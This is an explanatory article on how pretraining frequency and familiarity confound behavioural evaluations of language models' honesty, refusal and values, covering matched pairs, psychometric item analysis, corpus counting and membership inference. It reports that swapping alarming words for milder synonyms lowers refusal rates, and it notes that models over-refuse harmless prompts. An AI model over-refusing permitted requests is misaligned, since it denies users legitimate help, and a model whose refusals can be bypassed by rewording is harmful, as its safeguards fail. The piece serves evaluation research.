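# Controlling for pretraining frequency when measuring a language model's honesty, refusal and value consistency

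## Why a familiar prompt can look like good values

A behavioural evaluation scores a language model's responses to prompts. Developers and outside testers use these evaluations to judge whether a model is honest, whether it declines harmful requests, and whether the values it expresses stay the same from one question to the next. Each scored prompt is called an item, and the attribute the score is meant to measure, such as honesty, is called the construct. A high score may reflect a stable disposition, but it may also arise because the items resemble text that appeared often in the model's training data. In that case, the score is a poor guide to what the model will do when a user words things differently or raises a situation that few people have written about.

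A model can refuse a harmful request that contains an alarming word, then answer the same request when a milder synonym replaces that word. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) tested this substitution on eight open-weight models. On harmful prompts where a suitable synonym existed, the refusal rate fell by 8 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's refusal rate on a benchmark therefore depends partly on which words the benchmark's writers chose.

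The harmfulness of the answers rose much less, by at most 0.04 on an automated grader's measure, so most of the lost refusals did not turn into harmful help. Zhang and colleagues also did not count how often their words occur in training text. An alarming word and its synonym differ in connotation as well as frequency, so the experiment shows only that refusal depends on wording. This dependence also produces over-refusal, in which models refuse harmless requests, often because they contain alarming words. On harmless prompts containing such words, the same swap lowered refusal by 5 to 29 points. Some benchmark designers already allow for wording. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) applies 20 kinds of linguistic variation to 440 unsafe instructions, adding 8,800 prompts.

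Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the Internet. In a shorter second stage, often called alignment training, they train it on examples or ratings of the behaviour they want, such as following instructions and declining dangerous requests. A tester who then writes evaluation items in the field's usual phrases may be using wording that was common in both stages, so familiarity could affect the score.

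Wording that is familiar from the second stage, alignment training, can affect refusal by itself. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tested safety-trained Llama models on harmless fragments, such as ordinary events and pleas for help, extracted from the harmful queries used in their safety training. The models refused many of these fragments, but refused less as rewording moved the fragments further from the original queries. Counting words in the pretraining text would have missed this familiarity, because it came from alignment training.

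### Frequency, familiarity, contamination and comprehension

Pretraining frequency is how often a word, phrase, name, scenario or whole item occurs in the text used in the first stage of training. For example, the number 24 occurs more often than 23 in the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of English text used to train several open models. Testers can count occurrences in several ways, which sometimes give different results.

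Familiarity is how well a model has in effect learned a piece of text or content. Pretraining frequency is presumed to be its main cause and is often used to estimate it, but the two don't always match. For example, a plea for help that is rare on the web may be highly familiar to a model if safety training repeatedly paired it with a refusal.

Contamination is the extreme case, in which the training data contain the test items or their answers. If a questionnaire about moral values sits on a public web page beside its scoring key, a model trained on that page could give the approved answers consistently, and that consistency would be evidence of memory. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Chronicles of RiDiC* that many public datasets may have leaked into training data, and describe a move towards software that generates new test sets on demand.

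Unusual wording can also impair a model's comprehension of a prompt, which changes its behavioural score for a reason unrelated to its values. For example, a model cannot refuse a request because it is dangerous if it fails to recognise the danger.

Rare wording can lower a language model's accuracy by about eight percentage points even on mathematics problems, where the model's values play no part. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword school mathematics problems in more common and in rarer English. Three human annotators discarded every set in which the meaning had changed, leaving about 740 pairs. DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, solved 71.5% of the problems in common wording and 63.6% in rare wording. Llama-3.3-70B solved 88.8% and 80.5%, respectively.

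Some of those eight points may be due to complexity rather than frequency, because the rarer versions were also harder to read, at about a sixth-grade level compared with a fourth-grade level on a standard readability formula. Lu and colleagues found only a weak correlation between this kind of complexity and frequency, but they asked the rewording model for words that were both less common and more complex.

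### The levels at which a prompt can be familiar

A prompt is rarely entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar. The examples below separate six levels of familiarity, from a single word to the whole item.

| Level | More familiar | Less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "steal" | "purloin" |
| Phrase | "tell a lie" | "utter a falsehood" |
| Entity (a named person, place or thing) | The Yangtze | The Pequonnock River in Connecticut |
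| Scenario | A runaway trolley that will hit five people unless someone diverts it | The same choice, set in the control room of an irrigation canal |
| Format | A multiple-choice question with four options | The same decision, buried in a long email thread |
| Whole item | A question copied from a published benchmark | A question written last week |

A prompt can be familiar at one level and unfamiliar at another. An evaluator can describe the trolley problem in unusual words, or use ordinary words for a dilemma no one has written about. Changing only the wording tests only one kind of familiarity, so a model that passes both the original and the reworded prompt may still be relying on a scenario it saw often in pretraining.

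The usual tool is a matched pair, which is two versions of an item with the same meaning and stakes, one familiar and one unfamiliar. The familiarity gap is the model's score on the familiar versions minus its score on the unfamiliar ones. If a model declines 90% of harmful requests in stock wording and 75% of the unfamiliar versions, the gap is 15 percentage points. The gap can also be zero or negative.

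In grammar tests, the effect of rare words varies with the type of sentence and the method of testing. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) contains pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, built from words of controlled frequency. When six models answered yes-or-no questions about grammaticality, very rare words lowered average accuracy by about 18 points on one type of sentence involving reflexive pronouns and by about half that on other types. For one construction, accuracy fell by about 9 points with yes-or-no questions but did not fall when the testers compared the probabilities that models assigned to the two sentences. These results do not support applying one fixed correction for rare words to every score.

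### Frequency effects on ability, 2022 to 2026

Researchers first studied how pretraining frequency affects what models can do. Their early experiments used models that are now several generations old, so the figures are out of date, but the experimental designs are still relevant.

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, chose arithmetic. A system that has learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24. They tested GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, counted every number in the Pile, and defined a performance gap:

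gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

For multiplication, with two worked examples in the prompt, the gap was 77.6 points and average accuracy was 35.9%. Accuracy was more than 20 points higher for 24 than for 23. The model got 88% of addition problems right, but the gap was still about 17 points. There was almost no gap for converting decades to years once the prompt had enough examples, perhaps because the task only requires appending a zero. Even the "rare" numbers appeared in the Pile on the order of millions of times.

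These were correlations, and frequent numbers may also be easier to multiply for other reasons. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) addressed that objection more directly in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For factual questions such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about ten thousand.

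Kandpal and colleagues found that people given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that the rarer questions were not simply harder. They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full collection of web text and once after deleting the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model was much less accurate on questions that had originally had many documents. This is about the closest evidence to a causal demonstration in this literature, but it concerns facts about entities and leaves the other levels open.

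McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that a system trained on next-word prediction (autoregression) should do better when the task is common, when the correct answer is a likely string of words and, to a lesser degree, when the input is likely. They expect this even on tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant, such as decoding a simple letter-shift cipher, where the rule fully determines the answer. GPT-4 decoded the cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was improbable.

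How common the task was also affected performance. A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places appears over a hundred times more often in Internet text than one that shifts by 12. Given a 12-place message to decode about something "not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent, and a reader who did not know the right one might well accept it. Testing honesty or refusal presents a similar difficulty, since a stock refusal or claim of honesty is also very probable text. McCoy and colleagues did not test that case.

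They also leave the second stage of training out of their analysis, on the conjecture that next-word prediction shapes a model more because it lasts much longer. This conjecture is reasonable for arithmetic and ciphers, but less safe for refusal, which developers teach mostly in the second stage.

Later training has weakened the effect on ability without removing it. OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, to reason through problems before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. Its scores on common and rare versions of a task were at first nearly equal, because the tests had become too easy. When the researchers made sorting harder by using lists of words that all began with the same letter, o1 did substantially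 better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Behavioural evaluations can hide a familiarity gap in the same way if a model passes nearly every item in both versions.

The entity effect also persists in GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model. Braslavski and colleagues asked it to write about rivers, natural disasters and car models, then checked its statements against Wikipedia. They sorted the subjects by views of their English Wikipedia pages. Across the three domains, the evidence supported 74% to 88% of statements about the most viewed subjects and 50% to 63% of statements about the least viewed.

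The size of the gap depends on how the checking is done. When the checker also had pages from a Wikipedia search, popular subjects still scored clearly higher, but their lead narrowed from 24 points to 13 for rivers and from 25 to 14 for disasters, mainly because their own scores fell. Braslavski and colleagues think the main pages of popular subjects already held enough evidence, in which case the extra pages may only have confused the checker.

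All of these experiments test ability. A model that makes up the length of an obscure river has made an error, but it has been dishonest only if it had some sign that it lacked the answer. The results make it plausible that familiarity also affects scores for honesty, refusal and values, but they don't establish the size or even the direction of that effect.

### How educational testing met the same problem

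Suppose an arithmetic test asks how many balls a cricketer bowls in four overs. A pupil who doesn't know that an over has six balls can't answer, even if they can multiply four by six. The question favours pupils who know cricket, and a school that used such questions to compare them with other pupils would draw a false conclusion about who can multiply.

Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental attributes, call this kind of unwanted influence construct-irrelevant variance. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models in an audit of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The audit uses a strict theory of validity, under which a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. By this standard, a refusal benchmark measures a disposition to refuse only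 if that disposition causes the refusals. If the wording of the requests causes them instead, the benchmark's score measures something else.

"Just as good at multiplication" needs a precise meaning before anyone can compare the pupils. Psychometricians supply one by positing a latent trait, written θ (theta): an unobserved ability or disposition that a statistical model estimates from the whole pattern of a test-taker's passes and failures. In an evaluation of refusal, the test-takers are language models, a pass is a refusal of a harmful request, and θ is the strength of the disposition to refuse. The simplest model of this type gives each item a single parameter, its difficulty b:

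P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

θ and b lie on the same scale, and the chance of a pass depends only on the difference between them. An item's difficulty, b, is the value of θ at which that chance is one half. A test-taker with θ = 1 has a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, of passing an item with b = 0.

Suppose a second group of test-takers passes the same item only half the time. Two explanations fit the formula. In the first, the second group has the same level of the trait as the first group, θ = 1, but the item is harder for them, with b = 1 instead of 0. This is differential item functioning (DIF), which means that an item is easier for one group than for another among test-takers with the same level of the latent trait. In the second explanation, the item is equally hard for both groups, b = 0, but the second group has less of the trait, θ = 0. Psychometricians call a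 real difference in the trait impact. Both explanations predict a pass rate of 0.50, so no amount of data on this item alone can distinguish between them.

Other items can show whether the cricket question is at fault or the groups differ in arithmetic ability. Testers use anchor items, which they assume work alike for all groups, to put the groups on one scale. If the second group passes the anchors as often as the first, the groups have the same ability and the cricket question is at fault. If it falls behind on the anchors by a similar margin, the groups differ in ability. Statistical tests for differential item functioning (DIF) refine this comparison by matching test-takers on estimated ability before comparing their results on the suspect item.

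For language models, the groups might be models that were trained on an item and models that were not. An evaluator can also give both halves of a matched pair to the same models and check whether the unfamiliar half behaves like an item with a higher difficulty parameter, b. Stewart and colleagues grouped models by developer. If one company's models refuse more harmful requests overall, that is impact, and the benchmark may be working well. Differential item functioning (DIF) would mean that two models from different companies had equal overall refusal but different chances of refusing a particular request.

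A finding of DIF identifies an item that functions differently but not the cause, as Stewart and colleagues also stress. Whether the cause is a flaw depends on what the test is meant to measure. Knowledge of cricket is irrelevant to a test of arithmetic, but knowing the usual vocabulary of poisoning may be part of recognising a dangerous request.

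## Measuring how familiar a prompt is to a model

An evaluator who writes a matched pair needs evidence that one half is more familiar to the model than the other. The best evidence is the training text, which anyone can search if the developer has published it. Most developers don't publish it, so evaluators estimate familiarity from general word frequencies, the popularity of names, or the model's own probabilities and answers. These estimates cover more models, but they also depend on things other than familiarity.

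### Counting strings in open corpora

An evaluator can count how often any string occurs in a model's training data if that data is public, as it is for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models and for GPT-J, which was trained on the Pile. Reading through trillions of words for every search would take too long, so the counting tools build an index first. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. All occurrences of "tell a lie" are then next to each other in the list, and the engine only has to find the first and the last to count them. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), it counts a phrase of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average. Anyone can search several corpora this way on a public web page.

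The index is several times as large as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compresses it to 44% of the text's size but makes searches slower. Its index covers 46 terabytes of text, including the Pile and three snapshots of the web from early 2025. Searching for a short phrase takes up to 0.4 seconds and searching for a string of 1,000 characters takes 8 to 25 seconds, which is fast enough for a test with several hundred items.

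Counts suit words, names and short phrases. The count for a whole prompt is nearly always zero, even if most of the prompt is stock wording. Xu and colleagues therefore cut each benchmark question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and compute a proportion:

η = number of strings that occur at least once in the corpus / number of strings

They call an item clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between. They found that up to 40% of SQuAD, a well-known reading test, was contaminated in some web crawls. Short matches are much weaker evidence of contamination. Liu and colleagues took ordinary documents that they had kept out of the index and searched the Pile for matching text. At a typical token, about six of the tokens leading up to it matched.

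For a fact, the useful count is how often its two names occur together. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted some 10,000 names and terms in the exact stretches of text that OLMo received during training, which took 900 processors about a day. Counting the documents that contain both names gave figures that were only slightly too high, so most evaluators can use this simpler method.

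A search should include data from alignment training where it is public. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in data from Olmo 3's later training. The developers have since corrected this.

### Why exact counts miss paraphrases and translations

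An exact-match search does not count sentences that differ from the prompt by even one word. A question about lying to spare a friend's feelings can therefore have a count of zero even though thousands of web pages discuss white lies.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses the infini-gram index to trace a model's output back to training documents. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this tool on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the matching text into shorter fragments, which many documents shared, and the true source no longer came first. On passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored roughly 30 to 45 points below a rival on a standard ranking measure. Changing the names and places in a famous dilemma breaks up its text in the same way, but the dilemma stays as familiar as before.

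Newer tools can match text despite small changes in wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches 1.4 trillion tokens for phrases with similar words in the same order, allowing a few insertions and deletions. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 benchmark questions as contaminated. The softer search flagged 36 more, and inspection confirmed 29 of these, including mathematics problems that recurred with different numbers. The softer search still compares single words, so "U.S." does not match "United States".

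Finding a full paraphrase requires comparing meanings. Spiesberger and colleagues converted benchmark items and training texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts are similar. They then asked a language model whether the closest training texts posed the same task as the item. For two programming benchmarks, none of the standard methods that developers use to remove test items from training data removed more than 6.5% of the matches. When the researchers checked the judging model against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand, they found that it wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of unrelated pairs but missed up to 30% of the looser matches.

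Translations are even harder to find because they share almost no strings with the original. A model may have learned a dilemma that is common on German forums even if the corpus has no English version of it. An embedding model that covers both languages may find the German version, but a bilingual reader would have to check a sample of its matches.

A model can do better on a benchmark item even when its training data contains no version of that item, if it has seen others from the same benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues gave Olmo 3 further training on data that included reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. They included these at about the rate they had found such duplicates in real training data. Accuracy on the half the model had not trained on rose by 10 to 11 points, presumably because it had learned something about the benchmark's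 style of question. Counting how often each item appears in the training data would not detect this, so familiarity with the format needs to be measured separately.

### Word-frequency lists and the "Textual Frequency Law"

The simplest measure for a model with unpublished training data is a general word-frequency list, compiled from other large collections of text. It requires no access to the model and costs almost nothing. Lu and colleagues, whose reworded mathematics problems appeared in the previous section, combine the frequencies of a sentence's words by taking their geometric mean:

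sfreq(x) = (f(x₁) × f(x₂) × … × f(x_K))^(1/K)

Here K is the number of words in sentence x, and f(x₁) is the frequency of its first word. A geometric mean keeps one very common word from swamping the rest. Suppose, in round figures chosen for illustration, that "tell" occurs 400 times per million words, "a" 20,000 times, "lie" 60 times, "utter" 4 times and "falsehood" 0.5 times. Then:

- "tell a lie": (400 × 20,000 × 60)^(1/3) ≈ 783
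- "utter a falsehood": (4 × 20,000 × 0.5)^(1/3) ≈ 34

The common version scores about 23 times as high as the rare one.

Lu and colleagues propose as a "Textual Frequency Law" that, among sentences with the same meaning, models do better with the one that scores higher. Their rewording model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote ten commoner and ten rarer versions of each sentence, and they used the formula to pick the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring versions for the test. Accuracy was higher with common wording on every task, though by different amounts:

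| Task | Model | Rare wording | Common wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GPT-4o-mini | 60.7% | 68.7% |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Commonsense questions | GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| Commonsense questions | DeepSeek-V3 | 70.4% | 72.4% |
| Choosing a software tool | GPT-4o-mini | 60.5% | 66.7% |
| Choosing a software tool | DeepSeek-V3 | 61.4% | 64.0% |

The tool test had only about 114 pairs, so its differences amount to seven items for one model and three for the other. The mathematics result is more reliable, and the gap did not shrink with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, where it was about 5 points for the smallest model and nearly 8 for the largest (72 billion parameters).

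Lu and colleagues also report that common wording improved DeepSeek-V3's translations into 99 of 100 languages. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they scored each translation by its overlap with a reference translation of the original sentence. A faithful translation of unusual English would use unusual words and so overlap less.

The formula ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" receive the same score. It also gives a high score to "the chair lied to the rain", because the words are common even though hardly anyone has put them together. In Yoneda and colleagues' corpus, "importance of machine learning" occurs 12,662 times and "importance of the machine learning" 103 times. The longer phrase is over 100 times rarer, but it has a higher geometric mean because it adds "the", the most common word in English.

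Word lists also combine all meanings of a spelling, so the figure for "lie" includes uses about lying down. A word missing from the list has a frequency of zero, which makes the whole sentence's score zero unless the evaluator substitutes a small number. The formula is reasonable for pairs that share their grammar and differ in a few ordinary words, but poor for pairs with different sentence structures.

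### Page views and other signs of popularity

For people, places and events, researchers often estimate a model's familiarity from Wikipedia page views, as Braslavski and colleagues did for rivers and disasters. Page views are free and easily distinguish a famous river like the Yangtze from an obscure one like the Pequonnock. But they reflect what people have looked up recently, while training text accumulates over decades, so a minor politician in a week-long scandal can have more views than a much-studied medieval king. Researchers also have to match names shared by several people to the right pages by hand.

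Popularity is also a poor measure of how familiar a particular fact is. Merullo and colleagues measured how regularly a model's internal representations linked the two halves of a fact, such as a musician and an instrument. In OLMo, this regularity had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the two names occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the first name alone and 0.59 for the second. An honesty item about an obscure fact may therefore be unfamiliar to the model even if the person it concerns is famous. Page views are good enough to sort entities into broad bands, but for individual facts it is better to count the documents that mention both parts.

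### Perplexity under a reference model

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises how surprising the whole text was:

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/K) × Σ ln p(x_k | x₁, …, x_{k−1}))

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of a text's token probabilities. A three-token text with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 has a perplexity of about 4.6. Because it is based on a geometric mean, perplexity closely resembles Lu and colleagues' score, but it uses each token's probability in context, which makes it sensitive to word order and odd combinations. "The chair lied to the rain" should have a high perplexity under any competent model.

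Lu and colleagues write the logarithm of perplexity as −ln sfreq(x) plus two error terms, one for the model's misjudgement of general word frequencies and one for the effect of context. In the example about lying, the logarithm of the 23-fold ratio is about 3.1, so the errors for the two phrases would have to differ by more than 3.1 to reverse their order. Long sentences that differ in only one or two words have much smaller ratios, which the effect of context can easily outweigh. Lu and colleagues have no general bound on the context term.

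Measuring perplexity requires access to the probabilities a model assigns to text. An open model that has had only pretraining is a suitable reference, because alignment training changes those probabilities. Perplexity works best for comparing two sentences of similar length. In longer texts, later words have more context and are easier to predict, so average perplexity tends to fall with length.

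Text can be predictable without being common. A prompt that repeats one odd sentence twenty times has low perplexity by the end, although nobody may have written it before. There is also some evidence that probabilities are a weak guide to frequency. Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate how often a name occurred in GPT-J's training text from the probability and accuracy of the model's answers. Their estimates were within a factor of ten for 42% of names, compared with 31% for guessing the average frequency every time. For OLMo, estimates from the probabilities were no better than guessing the average. They tested only single names given as answers, so perplexity may work better or worse for whole prompts.

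### Testing whether the model can reproduce the item

An evaluator can give a model the first half of an item and see whether it supplies the rest. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) samples several continuations and measures how many short runs of words they share with the true ending. This requires only the model's text output, so it also works for closed models. It is the natural choice for detecting whether a whole item was in the training data. Researchers who study models' values use related tests on published questionnaires.

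A successful completion suggests, but does not prove, that the item was in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows that a model can complete a text exactly even when the text fails the usual tests of membership, which look for shared runs of tokens. Some endings are also easy to guess. Researchers can control for this by running the same test on newly written items in the same style. If the model completes those nearly as often, the test is measuring how predictable the endings are.

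A failed completion is even less informative, because the model may have learned the scenario and the approved answer without memorizing the wording, or its alignment training may discourage it from reciting long passages.

### Reading familiarity from internal activations

When a developer releases a model's weights but not its training data, researchers can examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Merullo and colleagues tested whether one linear formula could convert the activations for any musician into those for the musician's instrument, and ran the same test on 23 other kinds of fact. In the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo, the formula worked almost perfectly for kinds of fact whose two parts appeared together in the training data at least about 1,000 times on average. For GPT-J, the threshold was about 2,000.

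They then fitted a statistical model that estimated a name's frequency from how well the formula worked. When the model was fitted on OLMo and applied to GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of names, compared with 42% for estimates from probabilities alone. Some estimates were much further off. The constellation Boötes occurred 2,817 times in the Pile, but the estimate was 974,550. Princess Diana occurred 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 when the researchers started from Prince William and 131 when they started from Prince Harry.

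These probes could sort large groups of entities into rough bands of familiarity, but they are too erratic to use on single items. They also depend on facts that link one name to another, so they don't yet apply to a request for help with a crime or a question about loyalty.

### Closed models and the limits of membership inference

Membership inference tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. It performs poorly even under conditions that no outside evaluator has, although it seems the obvious tool for a closed model. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on random subsets of a web corpus. Some models had trained on each text and others had not, so the researchers could judge which group a target model resembled.

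Hayes and colleagues report the result as an AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. When models were trained on each text once, as is usual, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.55 for the largest model, which had about a billion parameters. Training a small model twice on half as much text raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. Frontier models are far larger and their developers do not supply thousands of comparison models, so evaluators have to use simpler methods, which the paper describes as often no better than guessing.

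Several earlier papers had reported much better results, with AUCs around 0.8. Many had used texts from after the model's training cut-off as the unseen examples. *SoK* (2024), a critical review, showed that a classifier with no access to the model could tell the seen and unseen texts apart by their vocabulary, mainly by the years they mentioned. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reached the same conclusion. Comparing old benchmark questions with recent ones raises the same problem, since they may differ in topic as well as familiarity. Recent work, including *OLMo-Detect* (2026) and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), has moved to models with public training data to avoid this problem.

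Better membership inference methods may still struggle to tell whether a text was in the training data. *Gap-K%* (2026) notes that most texts appear only a few times among trillions of words, so they leave a weak trace in the model. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) adds that unseen texts share so many phrases with seen ones that the boundary between them is blurred. This second problem matters most for behavioural evaluation, because a new prompt made of stock phrases is familiar to the model even though it was never in the training data. A negative membership inference result therefore does not justify calling an item unfamiliar.

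An evaluator of a closed model does better to combine measures that fail for different reasons. Word frequencies, counts from two or three open corpora, and perplexity under an open model are all available without the developer's help. If they agree on which half of a pair is more familiar, the pair is probably usable, and if they disagree, it is safer to rewrite it. Familiarity can also be estimated from the model's own output. Lu and colleagues had the tested model continue a set of texts and counted the words it produced, which improved their frequency estimates as judged by later translation scores. These words are an imperfect sample of the model's pretraining data because they also reflect its alignment training.

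### One value for each item and corpus

The same prompt can be familiar to one model and strange to another. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on different web corpora while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed. They compared each benchmark's vocabulary with each corpus by computing a cross-entropy:

UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) × log P(w)

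Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is the same share in the corpus. This measure is Lu and colleagues' score applied to a whole benchmark, on a logarithmic scale with the sign reversed. A lower value therefore means more familiar vocabulary.

An educational web corpus was closest in vocabulary to school science questions, while an older general corpus was closest to two tests of everyday common sense. On each of eight benchmarks, ranking three corpora by this measure gave the same order as ranking the resulting models by accuracy. Differences in the quality of the corpora could have contributed, so Kim and colleagues also filtered a single corpus towards the vocabulary of seven target benchmarks. Accuracy on those seven rose by about 14 points for each one-bit drop in cross-entropy, while four other benchmarks showed no such trend. These benchmarks tested the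 abilities of models without alignment training, and the size of the effect may not carry over to refusal or honesty.

An evaluator who compares several models should record familiarity for each combination of item and corpus, because averaging across corpora would hide the contrast that a test for differential item functioning (DIF) relies on. Corpus size also matters, since 1,000 occurrences of a phrase amount to 2.6 per billion tokens in the Pile, which has 380 billion tokens, but 0.3 per billion in a corpus of 3 trillion. Recording both the count and the rate is sensible because it is not clear which matters more for behaviour.

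### Checking a measure before relying on it

Using any indirect measure means assuming that it tracks the contents of the training data, which an evaluator can test only where those data are public. To do so, the evaluator computes the measure for a few hundred items, counts the same words or phrases in an open model's corpus, and checks whether the two rankings agree. Each level of familiarity should be tested separately, because page views may rank cities well but be no guide to how familiar a scenario is. The items on which the rankings disagree most are worth reading one by one, as the Boötes error shows.

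A familiarity measure that works on one model may not work on another. Merullo and colleagues' frequency estimates did well when transferred from OLMo to GPT-J, but from GPT-J to OLMo only 49% fell within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 41% for guessing the average. Checking a measure against a second open corpus gives some idea of how much its accuracy varies.

The evaluator should also choose the measure before looking at the behavioural scores. If they tried six measures and kept the one that best predicts refusal, refusal would seem to depend on familiarity even if the relationship were due to chance.

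| Level | Recommended measure | Validation check |
|---|---|---|
| Word | Word-frequency list, plus counts in public alignment-training data for alarming words | Compare with exact counts in an open corpus, and inspect words with several meanings |
| Phrase | Exact counts and a soft search for close variants; perplexity under an open model if sentence structure differs | Repeat the counts in a second corpus, and compare perplexity only between texts of similar length |
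| Entity | Documents that mention both the entity and the relevant fact; page views for broad bands | Compare page-view bands with document counts, and resolve shared names by hand |
| Scenario | Embedding search, followed by a language model's judgement of each close match | Label a sample of matches and non-matches by hand |
| Format | Search of pretraining and alignment data for the same layout and type of question | Confirm that the search finds known examples and rejects similar topics in other layouts |
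| Whole item | Share of 50-character strings found in open corpora; a reproduction test for closed models | Run the same test on newly written items in the same style |

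## Writing test items that differ only in familiarity

A familiarity gap is hard to interpret if the two halves of a matched pair also differ in some other way. Suppose an honesty item reads, "Your boss asks if you have finished the report. You have not. What do you tell her?" For the unfamiliar half, an evaluator could change the first sentence to "Your skipper asks if you have coiled the ropes." The lie would be about as minor as in the original, and the prompt would keep its length and plain style. "Your skipper asks if you have checked the lifejackets" would not work, because that lie could cause someone to drown.

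The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down what must stay the same: the request or choice, who could be harmed and how badly, and which response counts as a pass.
2. Choose one level of familiarity to vary, such as wording or scenario, and measure it in both versions.
3. Keep the length, format, point of view and register (how formal the language is) constant.
4. Check that people and the model understand both versions in the same way.
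5. Run both versions with the same settings and the same scorer.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) follows strict rules of this kind, though for a different purpose. It presents each moral scenario once in the second person and once in the third, to compare what models do with what they judge to be right. The two versions have the same facts, names and sentence order, and their token counts are within 15% of each other.

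Point of view is on the list because it can change a model's answer by itself. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) retold 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the point of view changed, four models changed their verdicts 24.3% of the time. The retellings also dropped the forum's stock phrases, so familiarity may account for some of the changed verdicts.

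### Common and rare wording

Only 738 of the 1,319 mathematics problems that Lu and colleagues had reworded passed their check for unchanged meaning. Those 738 were probably the easiest to reword, so the results may not hold for the whole benchmark.

Rare words also tend to be formal. For example, "purloin" is more formal than "steal". A writer can often avoid this by choosing words that are rare but plain, such as "winch". Connotation is harder to control. In the refusal experiment, for example, the synonyms that replaced alarming words were milder.

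*FreqBLiMP* controls frequency more tightly by replacing only nouns, verbs and adjectives and drawing the replacements from fixed bands of the Zipf scale. A word at 3 on this scale occurs about once per million words, and each additional point means it is ten times as frequent. The common band runs from 3.5 to 5.5 and the rarest from 1.2 to 2.2. Every base model (one without alignment training) assigned steadily lower probabilities to the sentences as the words became rarer, which confirmed that the manipulation had worked.

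An evaluator should rewrite both halves of a pair, because rewriting alone can lower scores. In the same benchmark, six of seven models scored slightly lower on newly generated sentences with common words than on the original test sentences, with a median drop of 1.6 points. An evaluator who compared original sentences with new ones containing rare words would have mistaken that drop for an effect of rarity.

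### Real and invented names

For entities, the usual method is to replace real names with invented ones. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) did this in *MemoReason* for 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, with 12 questions about each. They replaced every name, date and number, and wrote rules to keep the text coherent. For instance, if a passage mentions fourteen casualties, the new numbers of dead and injured must still add up to the new total. They also searched the web and Wikipedia to check that the invented names did not belong to anything real. A language model drafted the material, but people had to correct almost half of the questions and answers, and the annotation took about 200 hours.

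On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on the invented versions. When the answer stayed the same, the change ranged from a 6.0-point drop to a 1.5-point rise, and only three models had a statistically significant drop. On questions the text could not answer, where the right response was to decline, most changes were small, and they went in both directions.

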